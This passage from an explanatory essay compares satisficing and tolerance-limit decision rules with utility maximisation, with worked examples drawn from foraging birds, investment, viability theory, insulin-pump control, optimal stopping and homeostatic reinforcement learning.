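- *H*, the number of moves it can make between meals without starving.

Each move brings *d*ᵛ new points into view. The probability that none of them has food is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *d*ᵛ times. The organism needs *v* moves to reach food at the edge of its view, which leaves *H* − *v* moves for searching. So the probability of starving before the next meal is

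*Q* = (1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*)*d*ᵛ),

and the probability of surviving is 1 − *Q*.

In one example environment, one point in a thousand has food and each point leads to three others. An organism that sees four moves ahead and can go 40 moves without eating has 81 new points in view after each move and 36 moves for searching, so it sees 2,916 new points in time to reach any food there. *Q*, the chance that none of them has food, is 0.999²⁹¹⁶, or about 5.4 per cent. At that rate, fewer than one such organism in 250 would survive a hundred meals. Increasing its storage by a quarter, to 50 moves, reduces *Q* to 2.4 per cent. Seeing one move further with the original storage reduces *Q* to about 0.02 per cent, and 98 organisms in 100 survive a hundred meals. Vision helps more because each extra move of it triples the number of new points in view. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*,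 a loose modern simulation of the model, also illustrates the value of vision and direct movement when food is rare.

Simon then gave the organism several needs, such as food and water, each with its own store. It still doesn't need a rate of exchange between them. It can look for whatever is running short, and if two stores are low, it can start with the one closer to running out. He concluded that such an organism can survive with very simple mechanisms of perception and choice, and that there is no need to postulate a utility function for it. In his autobiography, quoted in *Simon’s Models of My Life*, he called the needs incommensurable and added that natural selection predicts only that survivors will be fit enough.

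The conclusion depends on how Simon designed the environment. Because the food is scattered at random, no path is more promising than another until food comes into view, so the organism would gain nothing by planning its route. If food tended to grow near water, an organism that remembered where it had drunk would do better. Simon also showed only that the organism can do without a utility function, and an observer could still use one to describe its behaviour.

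He retold the model as a short story, "The Apple", which *a short story by herbert simon* (2020) reproduces. Its hero, Hugo, lives in a castle with endless rooms and one-way doors. A few rooms contain a table laid with food, and he can see five or six rooms ahead through the glass doors. He spends about three hours a day looking for a meal and ten wandering idly and daydreaming. One day he comes to a table with only rye bread, thinks of white bread, and walks on. As his tastes develop, his searches take longer. In the model's terms, his rising aspiration level has reduced *p*, because fewer tables now count as food.

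### Ten units by dusk

Simon's organism never has to choose between a safe meal and a risky one. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of energy by dusk to survive a winter night. One food patch offers 8 units for certain, and another offers an even chance of 0 or 12. The safe patch has the higher average, 8 units against 6, but the bird should choose the risky one, because 8 units would not keep it alive and the risky patch gives it a one-in-two chance of surviving.

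If the bird needs only 6 units, it should take the 8, because the safe patch guarantees survival and the gamble would kill it half the time. Under what biologists call the *energy-budget rule*, an animal should avoid risk when it can expect to meet its requirement and seek risk when it can't.

The best-chance rule therefore makes the same bird cautious on one day and risk-seeking on another, even though its tastes haven't changed. Under the expected-value rule, a bird that needs 6 units could accept the gamble, because the average is exactly 6. A bird that needs 10 units and insists on a 90 per cent chance of survival would find neither patch acceptable, although it would still have to choose somewhere to feed.

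An animal usually makes several such choices in a day, so a designer also has to add foresight. One method is to work backwards from dusk. Let *S*ₜ(*x*) be the bird's best chance of survival if it has *x* units at time *t*. At dusk this is 1 if *x* is at least the requirement, and 0 if not. At any earlier time,

*S*ₜ(*x*) = the highest value, over the available actions, of the average of *S*ₜ₊₁(*x*′),

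where *x*′ is the bird's energy after the action.

Suppose the bird needs 10 units to survive and can choose once in the morning and once in the afternoon, each time between 4 units for certain and an even chance of 0 or 6. Playing safe twice gives it only 8 units, so it should gamble once. If it gambles in the morning and wins, it has 6 units, and the safe 4 in the afternoon will bring it to exactly 10. Gambling again would then halve its chance of survival. The best policy is therefore a rule for what to do at each energy level and time, rather than a fixed attitude to risk.

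### Safety first

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a similar rule for investment in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952). He argued that people often care more about avoiding disaster than about doing as well as possible, and that an investor should therefore minimise the probability of ending up at or below a disaster level *d*.

Roy's investor doesn't know the full range of probabilities, only an investment's average result, *m*, and its standard deviation, σ, a measure of how widely the results spread around the average. That is enough for an upper limit on the risk. By a theorem of the Russian mathematician Chebyshev, as long as *m* is above *d*,

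P(result ≤ *d*) ≤ σ²/(*m* − *d*)².

To make this limit as low as possible, the investor picks the investment with the highest value of

(*m* − *d*)/σ.

This ratio is the number of standard deviations between the average result and disaster. Suppose someone with £100 would be in serious trouble with £90 or less at the end of the year. One fund has an average result of £105 and a standard deviation of £5, and another has an average of £110 and a standard deviation of £15. The ratios are 3 and 1.33, so the investor should take the steadier fund. By Chebyshev's inequality, the risk of disaster is at most 11 per cent for the first fund and 56 per cent for the second. If the results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the actual risks are much lower, about 0.1 and 9 per cent, but the first fund is still safer.

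Now suppose the investor owes £108 at the end of the year. The steadier fund's ratio is (105 − 108)/5, or −0.6, and the riskier fund's is 0.13, so the riskier fund is the better choice. Chebyshev's theorem doesn't apply when the average is below the disaster level. But if returns are normally distributed, the steadier fund has about a 27 per cent chance of covering the debt, and the riskier fund has about a 55 per cent chance.

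*Foraging Theory* (Stephens and Krebs, 1986) covers shortfall models, in which biologists use the same ratio with its sign reversed and call it the *z-score*. The original ratio gives a general form of the energy-budget rule. If two food sources have the same average, and it is above the requirement, the animal should prefer the one with the smaller spread because that makes the ratio larger. If the average is below the requirement, the ratio is negative, and the animal should prefer the larger spread because that brings the ratio closer to zero.

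### The junco experiments

In 1980 the ecologist Thomas Caraco and two colleagues published the first direct test of the rule, using yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. The same birds avoided risk when they could expect to find enough food for the day and sought risk when they could not. Caraco repeated the test with four birds of a related species in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos* (1981).

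Caraco kept each bird in an aviary at 10 °C, where it needed about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight. He let it feed for the first 90 minutes of the day, withheld food for one to four hours, and then offered it two dishes. One dish always had the same number of seeds, for example four. The other had one of two numbers with equal probability, such as none or eight, with the same average as the first dish. The bird had 24 trials to learn what the dishes offered and then made 25 choices. Caraco counted it as preferring a dish if it chose that dish at least 18 times. By changing the length of the fast and the rate of feeding, he put the birds on course to get more food than they needed, less, or about the same.

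| Expected food for the day | Experiments | Preferred constant dish | No clear preference | Preferred variable dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than needed | 34 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| About what was needed | 30 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Less than needed | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

This reversal is striking, and two of the birds went through all three conditions, but the 84 experiments came from only four birds. The seed counts also make it hard to argue that the birds were maximising their chance of meeting the requirement. In the poorest condition, a bird still needed about 600 seeds with four and a half hours left, and at an average of 60 seeds an hour it would get 270. The best result from the variable dish was twice the average, so even a bird that got the best result every time would have eaten only 540 more by the end of the day. Choosing the variable dish could not have saved it unless it could survive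 the night on less than it needed to keep its weight. At most, the juncos were following a rule of thumb that usually helps hungry birds in the wild.

A reviewer of Caraco's article suggested that an animal in a permanently poor environment might do better to reduce its energy needs and keep avoiding risk. The two dishes did not allow for this.

Later reviews of the published experiments, in 1996 and 2013, both found only weak support for the rule. By 2013 most studies had failed to find the switch, even though positive results are probably easier to publish, and the share of failures was growing. The failures tended to involve larger species, possibly because the theory was about a small bird on a winter's day, and a large animal with more stored fat can survive a few bad days. The 2013 review also argued that even the early experiments should not have been expected to support the theory,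 mainly because the theory implausibly assumes that the animals know the probabilities.

Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker (1999) were more positive about the wider field, arguing that risk-sensitive behaviour seems to evolve easily because it is found in many kinds of animals. But an animal can be sensitive to risk without switching at its energy requirement. There is some evidence of a switch in people. In an experiment described in *Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses*, participants chose a risky option more often when they needed more points.

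Even a clear switch would not show that an animal uses a tolerance rule. When the biologist Ward proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimal foraging theory, Nonacs and Dill replied in *Is satisficing an alternative to optimal foraging theory?* that the optimality approach already generates many testable alternatives of its own. The energy-budget rule is one of them, since it follows from maximising the chance of survival. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that maximise expected total reward but must stop if their budget runs out. Agents with a large enough budget take the action with the highest expected reward, and the budget needed for this shrinks as less time remains. Under certain conditions, agents with a small budget choose the action with the best chance of survival, regardless of its reward.

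### When the agent has to learn the odds

An animal that doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate them from experience, and its aspiration level can guide what it tries next. Shinriki and colleagues study a rule of this kind called *Risk-sensitive Satisficing*. For each option the agent calculates

value = share of past trials spent on it × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

and takes the option with the highest value.

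Suppose an animal has found food on half of its 80 visits to one patch and on 45 per cent of its 20 visits to another. Each patch's value is its share of the visits times the difference between its success rate and the animal's aspiration level. If the aspiration level is a success rate of 40 per cent, the values are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the animal stays with the familiar patch. If the level is 60 per cent, the values are 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 and 0.2 × (−0.15) = −0.03, so it goes to the less familiar patch, even though its record there is worse. When every option falls short of the aspiration level, one that the animal has hardly tried has a value near zero, as if it just met that level.

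This agent explores without being told when to, but if its aspiration level is higher than any option can reach, it never settles down. Shinriki and colleagues found in simulations that adjusting the level in response to evidence reduced the resulting losses. They also point out that the change in attitude to risk fits the findings on foraging, but later reviews make this weaker support than it sounds. The support is also limited because the rule concerns unfamiliar options more than variable ones. An animal that knows both patches well and has visited them equally often would go to the one with the better average.

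### Gambling on delays

The energy-budget rule applies to delays as well as amounts. If a starving animal can't survive a fixed five-minute wait for food, it should prefer an even chance of waiting one minute or nine. An animal in no danger has no such reason to prefer a variable delay. Yet according to *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, animals almost universally prefer variable delays to fixed ones.

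This suggests that something other than the energy budget affects the choice. Perhaps animals value food much less the longer they wait for it. If its value is 1 divided by the delay in minutes, food after five minutes is worth 0.2, while the gamble is worth ½ × (1 + 1/9), or about 0.56. An agent with this utility function would gamble whether or not it was hungry.

### Thirty metres from the wall

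Delay causes a different problem for an agent that waits until a variable leaves its band. Imagine a car on a straight road, travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall. The brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it needs

20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. At 30 metres from the wall its speed is legal, it hasn't touched anything, and every variable is within its limits. But the crash is already unavoidable. If the driver brakes as hard as possible, the car will still hit the wall at 10 m/s.

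The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed *viability theory* for problems like this and set it out in a book of that name in 1991. The theory starts with the set *K* of all states in which every variable is within its limits. The *viability kernel* is the part of *K* from which some course of action keeps the system in *K* from then on. A state of the car consists of its distance from the wall, *s*, and its speed, *v*. For every legal speed, the kernel contains the states with

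*s* ≥ *v*²/10.

At 30 metres, the car must be going no faster than about 17.3 m/s. The kernel shows how far before the limit an agent has to act. It also explains why the limit for action can depend on several variables at once, since 30 metres is plenty of room at 10 m/s but too little at 20 m/s.

Well inside the kernel, many actions are acceptable. The driver at 200 metres can accelerate a little, slow down or do nothing. Aubin's *inertia principle* is to keep the current action until the state reaches the edge of the kernel. The driver would hold a steady speed until the car was 40 metres from the wall and then brake fully. This saves effort and prevents dithering, but it is dangerous if the driver's model of the car is slightly wrong. If the road is wet and braking slows the car by only 4 m/s every second, stopping takes 50 metres, and a driver who waits until 40 will hit the wall at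 about 9 m/s. A sensible driver computes the kernel assuming poor brakes and slow reactions, and acts at its edge.

Luc Doyen and Patrick Saint-Pierre proposed in 1997 that when the state is outside the kernel, the agent should minimise the total time the system spends outside its limits. If a room is at 16 °C, its band starts at 18 °C and the heater can raise the temperature by at most two degrees an hour, the agent should run the heater at full power, which brings the room into its band after an hour. Unlike the penalties for soft limits, the rule needs no rate of exchange between variables. But it takes no account of how far outside the limits a variable goes, so an hour at 0 °C counts as less bad than two hours at 17 °C. It also gives the driver at 30 metres no reason to brake, because after an irreversible crash the time outside the limits is infinite whatever the driver does, even though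 hitting a wall at 10 m/s is much better than hitting it at 20 m/s.

Most economic models *discount* later outcomes, but viability theory does not. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, damage in 50 years has less than a tenth of the weight of the same damage today. Under a viability rule, going outside the limits in 50 years counts as much as doing so tomorrow, which may appeal to someone who manages a fishery for their grandchildren. However, when random events can push a system out of its limits from any state, no state is safe for ever and the kernel is empty. A risk of 1 per cent each year leaves a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Doyen and Michel De Lara therefore worked with states from which some policy keeps the system within its limits for a given period with at least a given probability. This applies the threshold rule to a whole course of events.

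Calculating a kernel also takes a lot of computation. A computer that divides each variable into 100 steps must check 10,000 states for two variables and a trillion for six.

### Keeping blood glucose in a zone

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little lets their blood glucose rise, which damages the body over the years, and too much can make them lose consciousness within hours. Injected insulin goes on working for several hours and nobody can take it out again. So the problem resembles the car's: someone's glucose may be in a healthy range while an earlier dose is already taking it dangerously low. (The person can still eat something sweet, which is more than the driver can do.)

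Grosman, Dassau and colleagues (2010), in *Zone Model Predictive Control*, proposed an insulin pump controller that uses a tolerance band instead of a set point. It uses model predictive control, but a predicted glucose level adds to the penalty for a series of doses only if it is outside the zone. Suppose the zone runs from 80 to 140 milligrams per 100 millilitres and the controller predicts readings of 150, 135 and 120. The deviations are 10, 0 and 0, so there is little reason to give more insulin. With a set point of 110, the deviations would be 40, 25 and 10, and the controller might add insulin when glucose is already falling. The zone also keeps the pump from reacting to small sensor errors.

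Tandem's commercial system, Control-IQ, works similarly. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. During the day, it keeps the pump's usual rate while the prediction is between 112.5 and 160. It reduces the rate if the prediction is lower, stops insulin if it is below 70, and increases the rate if it is above 160. If the prediction exceeds 180, the pump can add a larger dose, at most once an hour. It calculates this dose from a target of 110, so it also uses a set point when predicted glucose is far enough above the band.

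Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested closed-loop control in 168 participants aged 14 and over in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Of these, 112 used the system and 56 used a glucose sensor and a pump without automatic control. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the first group and stayed at 59 per cent in the second. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The system also reduced time with low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) by 0.88 percentage points, or about 13 minutes a day.

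The trial is good evidence that automatic control helps, but not that a zone works better than a set point, because the comparison group had no automatic controller. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an earlier commercial system, used a single target of 120. Control-IQ users still had to enter their meals, because a pump that responds only after glucose rises gives insulin too late.

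## Rewriting tolerance limits as a utility function

The zone controller for blood glucose chooses the doses with the lowest total penalty. With the sign of the penalty reversed, the same doses have the highest score, so a device built around a tolerance band can also be a maximiser. Some other tolerance rules, such as the threshold rule for gambles, are hard to rewrite as utility functions. The translations that do work differ in how much we can learn from them about the agent, and a good way to compare them is by the choices each one rules out.

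### A utility function for anything

One participant in the LessWrong thread described a utility function that fits any agent whose behaviour a computer could calculate. At each moment, the function assigns a utility of 1 to the action the agent will actually take and 0 to all the others, so the agent always takes the action with the highest utility.

For the thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, the recipe assigns "heating off" a utility of 1 at 20 °C if the room is cooling and 0 if it is warming. The recipe works just as well for someone who eats the sandwich on Monday and the leftovers on Tuesday, or for someone with circular preferences.

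The recipe fits every possible behaviour, so it cannot explain why an agent does one thing rather than another. An observer must know what the agent will do before writing down the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, by contrast, carry over from one choice to another. Once an observer has found that the square-root agent values £4 at ⅔ of the utility of £9, they can predict that it will keep the £4 when offered a 60 per cent chance of £9, but give it up for a 70 per cent chance. As another participant pointed out, the recipe's utilities are no use for comparing scenarios or calculating expected utilities.

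The recipe's defender made the more modest claim that a utility description never has to be much longer than the shortest description of the agent, because the recipe adds only a few lines. A utility function may also be a compact description in many cases, such as for a chess program that tries to win. pjeby compared the claim about length to praising a new file format for needing only a few more bytes than the old one to store the same information.

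pjeby also argued that "the choice of how you represent a computation is not value-neutral", even if speed is all that matters. Roman and Arabic numerals stand for the same numbers, but multiplying XLVII by XXIX is much easier in Arabic ones. According to pjeby, utility functions suit machines but are a clumsy notation for human choices, and anyone who uses them to predict people will work harder for worse answers.

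Part of the argument was that a single score hides indecision. The limits do not rank the cooked meal against the takeaway, and an agent that notices this has a reason to look for another option or think again. The first scorer gave the same meals 61 and 62, which puts them in a definite order without showing that the weights were guesses.

Perplexed replied that an agent needs a complete ranking only at the moment of decision and can keep all the underlying information until then. Another participant suggested recording how uncertain each score is. If scores of 61 and 62 could each be wrong by ten points, the agent can work out whether finding out more before choosing is worthwhile. pjeby objected that this requires a second system to manage the uncertainty, and perhaps a third to manage the second.

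The suggestion answers the objection that a maximiser cannot be undecided. But each such addition to a utility model weakens the case that it is simpler than a set of limits. Nobody in the thread tested which notation predicts people better, so pjeby's claim about human choices is still a conjecture.

### One inside the band, zero outside

A more informative translation gives an outcome a utility of 1 if every variable is within its band and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of an option is then

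1 × P(inside) + 0 × P(outside) = P(inside).

This is why the best-chance rule for the cottages amounts to maximising expected utility, and it means that the rule satisfies all four axioms.

Unlike the recipe from the thread, this function rules out many choices. Suppose one cottage has a 90 per cent chance of being 20 °C and a 10 per cent chance of being 0 °C, and another has an 89 per cent chance of being 20 °C and an 11 per cent chance of being 17.9 °C. A guest with this utility function has to take the first, because it is more likely to be in the band. Most people would surely take the second, so this is not their utility function.

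With several variables, the agent can give each a 1 if it is within its limits and a 0 otherwise, then multiply them, so that the product is 1 only if all of them are within their limits. Adding them would count the limits met, and the expected count is the same whether or not failures tend to coincide. If a dinner has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of two limits, the expected sum is 1.8 in either case. The expected product is the chance of meeting both limits, which is 90 per cent if the failures always coincide and 80 per cent if they never do.

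Simon assigned satisfactory outcomes a value of 1 and unsatisfactory outcomes a value of 0. If at least one option is certain to be satisfactory, a maximiser with this utility function and a chooser who follows Simon's rule accept the same options. If no option is certain to be satisfactory, the maximiser prefers a 99 per cent chance of a satisfactory outcome to a 98 per cent chance, while Simon's chooser accepts neither and keeps looking or lowers the aspiration level.

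With the 0-or-1 function, the agent also chooses the same way whether all the options are acceptable or none are. If all the dinners score 1, it may take any of them, and if they all score 0, it may still take any of them, including a takeaway for £150. The scores give it no reason to keep looking in the second case.

Simon also suggested that a function with only two values could approximate an ordinary utility function. A house seller's utility might rise steeply up to about $15,000 and be almost flat beyond it, so the seller would lose little by treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good. On this reading, the aspiration level is a simplified utility function rather than an alternative to one.

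### A target that nobody knows exactly

People often don't know exactly where their limits lie. Castagnoli and LiCalzi's *Expected utility without utility* (1996) is about an agent who wants to reach a target but doesn't know for certain what it is.

Call the target *T* and the result of an option *X*, and suppose that they are independent, so that learning one reveals nothing about the other. The probability of reaching the target is

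P(*T* ≤ *X*) = Σ P(*X* = *x*) × P(*T* ≤ *x*).

The right-hand side multiplies P(*T* ≤ *x*) for each result *x* by the probability of that result and adds the products. This is an expected utility in which the utility of *x* is the probability that *x* is enough.

Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A sure 50 then has a 0.50 chance of being enough. An even chance of 20 or 90 scores

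½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.55,

so the agent should gamble. If the agent knew that the target was exactly 50, the sure 50 would score 1 and the gamble only 0.5.

A utility function can also be rewritten as an uncertain target. The square-root agent's utilities for sums from £0 to £9 run from 0 to 3. Dividing them by 3 changes only the unit and makes them run from 0 to 1, like probabilities. The agent therefore chooses as if it needed an unknown amount of at most £9, and £*x* had a probability of √*x*/3 of being enough. The £4 is enough with probability ⅔ and the coin toss with probability ½, so the agent takes the £4, as before. This choice can be described either as caution about money or as a belief that the target is probably low.

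This requires several conditions:

- The utility function must be bounded, or nobody could rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
- It must never fall as the result grows. Fullness, which can be too high, needs a second limit.
- If it jumps at some value, it must already have the higher level at that value, because exactly meeting the target counts as success.
- The target must be independent of the result. An investor who wants to keep up with neighbours owning the same shares does not meet this condition, because the target rises whenever the shares do.
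- The target must stay the same when the agent faces a different set of options.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave axioms from which one can derive an agent's utilities and subjective probabilities. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved that the same axioms imply that one should maximise the probability of meeting an uncertain target. LiCalzi (2009) calls this procedure and maximising expected utility "normatively and observationally equivalent". An experimenter who sees only choices therefore cannot tell whether someone is using a target or a utility function, and the theorem is not evidence for either.

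The change of language can still be useful. Suppose a car company expects a rival's next model to manage 40, 45 or 50 miles per gallon, with equal probability. An engineer may have no idea of the utility of 45 miles per gallon, but can see that it has a two-in-three chance of at least matching the rival. The change may also lead to different explanations of behaviour. In Allais' paradox, many people make a pair of choices that violates the independence axiom. LiCalzi explains this by letting the target depend on the context, whereas prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice, assumes that people distort the probabilities. LiCalzi's explanation violates the last condition in the list, so the agent no longer has one utility function for both choices.

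A band can have uncertain limits too. Suppose the cottage guest's lower limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 16 to 18 °C, and the upper limit anywhere from 22 to 24 °C. The utility of a temperature is the probability that it lies between the two limits. It rises from 0 at 16 °C to 1 at 18 °C, stays at 1 up to 22 °C, and falls to 0 at 24 °C. A room at 17.9 °C now scores 0.95 and one at 5 °C scores 0, so the guest no longer treats them alike.

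When a choice involves several variables, uncertain limits allow the trade-offs that sharp limits exclude. Suppose the person choosing dinner thinks the cooked meal is certainly cheap enough and has a 70 per cent chance of being quick enough, while the takeaway is certainly quick enough but has only a 40 per cent chance of being cheap enough. The person no longer faces a no-win choice, because the cooked meal is more likely to meet both limits and is therefore better. Comparing these probabilities lets the person trade minutes against pounds.

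*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that the reverse translation can fail when there are several variables. Suppose someone assigns a utility of 0 to going out with neither an umbrella nor a raincoat, 0.8 to having just one of them, and 1 to having both. If these utilities were the probabilities of having everything they need, the chance of not needing the raincoat would be 0.8, and so would the chance of not needing the umbrella. The chance of needing neither would then be at least 0.6, but going out with neither has a utility of 0, so no pair of targets that must both be met fits these numbers.

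A looser scheme, in which utility depends on which targets an outcome meets, covers more cases, but not all. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares some of these cases with the ways machines fail. A chain breaks if one link does, just as a dinner fails if it falls outside one limit. A plane that can fly on either of two engines crashes only if both stop, just as someone with an umbrella and a raincoat gets wet only if both fail.

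### When stopping early is the best policy

None of these functions includes the cost of looking for more options. In the appendix to his 1955 article, Simon considered a seller who sets an acceptance price each day and knows how likely different offers are. The seller can then choose the acceptance prices that maximise the expected sale price, and carry out this plan by taking the first satisfactory offer.

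The economist Radner, in *Satisficing*, describes a standard version of the problem. Offers are independent of each other and come from the same known distribution, each costs the same amount to obtain, and the seller wants the highest expected price after costs. The best rule is to stop at the first offer that reaches a fixed level *a*. At that level, the expected gain from one more offer equals its cost *c*:

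E[max(*X* − *a*, 0)] = *c*.

Suppose a seller gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and each week of waiting costs $200. If the current offer is $18,000, the next has a one-in-five chance of being higher, and would then be $1,000 higher on average. The expected gain from waiting another week is $200, which equals the cost, so the seller should accept $18,000 or more and refuse anything less. On average, this seller waits five weeks, sells for $19,000 and keeps $18,000 after costs.

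A seller who accepts anything above $15,000 waits two weeks on average and keeps an average of $17,100 after waiting costs. One who holds out for $19,500 waits an average of 20 weeks and keeps $15,750. Both satisfice, but the optimal acceptance level is $18,000. If waiting cost $800 a week, it would be $16,000.

The result depends on the seller knowing the distribution of offers. Radner notes that some fairly simple and plausible search problems have no optimal aspiration level, even one that changes with past offers. For example, the seller might not know whether the market is weak, with every offer at $12,000, or strong, with offers of $15,000 and $25,000 equally likely. The seller should accept a first offer of $12,000, because it reveals a weak market, but should refuse a first offer of $15,000 and wait for $25,000, because it reveals a strong one. No acceptance price can produce both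 choices, since a seller whose price is low enough to accept $12,000 would also accept $15,000.

Working out the best level also takes effort. One could count that effort too and look for the best way to find the level, but this second search also takes effort. Radner concludes that, as these searches stack up, it eventually stops being useful to assume that people search optimally. So counting the effort of search can make a satisficer a maximiser in a well-defined problem, but it doesn't show that every satisficer is one.

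Radner gives a more general result that favours simple rules. A manager supervises several activities but can work on only one at a time. Each activity tends to improve while the manager attends to it and to decline otherwise. A manager who always works on the activity doing worst is "putting out fires". Suppose an activity gains three points a day on average with attention and loses one without it. With three activities, each gets a third of the manager's time, so it gains 3 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ = ⅓ of a point a day. With five, each loses a fifth of a point a day, and sooner or later one will fail.

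Radner reports that if any way of dividing the manager's attention gives a chance of keeping all the activities above zero forever, putting out fires does too. The rule needs no weights or probabilities, but it needs comparable measures of how badly each activity is doing. The theorem doesn't establish that the rule gives the *best* chance of survival. It also leaves out the time lost in switching between activities, which was a serious problem for the hungry and thirsty animal walking between bush and pond.

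### Reward as a fall in drive

Living bodies also regulate themselves over time, and reinforcement learning provides the most thorough translation of this regulation into a utility function. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually learns which behaviour brings the highest total. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1.

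The standard theory takes rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, object that this can become circular, because animals are said to seek reward and reward is defined as whatever they seek. Perplexed's definition of utility as whatever a person's decisions maximise has the same weakness. Keramati and Gutkin start instead from the state of the body, which a physiologist can measure.

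They revive an idea from the psychologist Clark Hull, who held in the 1940s that animals act to reduce their needs. If the body's variables are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, with set points *h*₁\*, *h*₂\*, …, the animal's *drive* is

*D* = (Σ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*).

The constants *m* and *n* determine its shape. If both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points, so an animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water has a drive of 5. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

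reward = drive before − drive after.

If a single variable has a set point of 10 and drive equals the distance from that point, moving from 6 to 9 reduces the drive from 4 to 1 and gives a reward of 3. Moving from 6 to 15 overshoots the set point, raises the drive from 4 to 5, and gives a reward of −1.

One can replace the set point with a band from 8 to 12 and measure deviation as the distance outside the band. Going from 6 to 9 then earns 2, because it removes a deviation of 2, and going from 6 to 15 still earns −1. Going from 9 to either 10 or 11 earns 0, although going to 10 would have earned 1 with the set point. Every move within the band earns 0, so ties return.

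Let *D*₀ be the drive at the start and *D*ₜ the drive after *t* steps. The total discounted reward is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice. *D*₁ has a total coefficient of −1 + γ, *D*₂ has −γ + γ², and so on. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(*t*−1) *D*ₜ, summed from *t* = 1.

The agent cannot change *D*₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so maximising the total reward minimises the discounted sum of the deviations. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. With an infinite sum, the result also holds for other paths, provided the drive stays bounded.

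Three ways of correcting a deviation of 4 show what discounting does.

| Drive at each step | Total reward if γ = 0.9 | Total reward if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, then 2, then 0 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4, then 6, then 0 | 3.4 | 4 |

Without discounting, the agent has no reason to prefer the direct path. A detour through a drive of 1,000 would also earn 4, because the punishment on the way out and the reward on the way back cancel. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable. This conclusion holds only if reward is a *change* in drive. An agent that received a punishment equal to its drive at every step would prefer the direct path even without discounting.

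The derivation does not depend on *D* being about the body. It works equally well for a tolerance band or for the number of unread messages in someone's inbox. The theory's biological content therefore lies in the choice of variables, set points and the shape of *D*. If researchers fix these before they watch the animal, its behaviour can prove those choices wrong, which is impossible with the recipe from the LessWrong thread.

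### What the shape of the drive implies

With one variable, the drive is the deviation raised to the power *n*/*m*. If *n* is greater than *m*, the drive grows faster than the deviation, so large deviations count for more than their share. Keramati and Gutkin assume that *n* > *m* > 1. (Their first paper on the theory, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, has *m* and *n* the other way round, which would reverse the result for risk.)

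Suppose *n*/*m* is 2 and an animal is 4 units short of food, so that its drive is 16. Getting 2 units for certain would reduce the drive to 4, a reward of 12. An even chance of getting nothing or 4 units would give a reward of 0 or 16, which averages 8, so the animal takes the certain food.

If the drive equalled the distance, both options would earn 2 on average and the animal would be indifferent. But even this animal becomes cautious close to its set point. When it is 2 units short, taking the certain two units earns 2, whereas the gamble earns nothing because it leaves the animal either 2 short or 2 over.

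Keramati and Gutkin explain this caution by the danger of rare but severe deviations. But a small deviation can also be fatal. The bird needed 10 units by dusk and had to choose between 8 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 12. With a set point of 10 and a squared drive, the 8 units leave a drive of 4, while the gamble leaves 100 or 4, an average of 52, so the bird would take the 8 units and die. With a utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, it would gamble. Two reasonable ways of turning "stay within limits" into a number therefore lead to opposite choices.

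The shape also makes needs interact. With the straight-line distance, an animal that lacks only 3 units of food gets a reward of 3 from eating them. If it also lacks 4 units of water, the same meal reduces its drive from 5 to 4, so the reward is only 1. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which thirst weakens responses for food and hunger weakens responses for water. A weighted sum like the dinner scores could not produce this effect, because each unit of fullness always adds the same number of points.

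### Acting before the deviation

Because the agent maximises a total over time, it can accept a deviation now to avoid a larger one later. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment in which animals received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance.

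Suppose the alcohol will lower an animal's temperature by 2 degrees, and the animal can warm up by 1 degree beforehand. Warming up changes its deviations from 0 and then 2 degrees to 1 and then 1. With a squared drive and γ at 0.9, the total drive is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if the animal warms up and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 if it doesn't, so warming up is worthwhile. If the drive equals the size of the deviation, warming up still gives 1.9 but not warming up gives 1.8, so the animal should do nothing. With a tolerance band of 1 degree either side of normal, the total drive is zero if the animal warms up, because both deviations stay inside the band.

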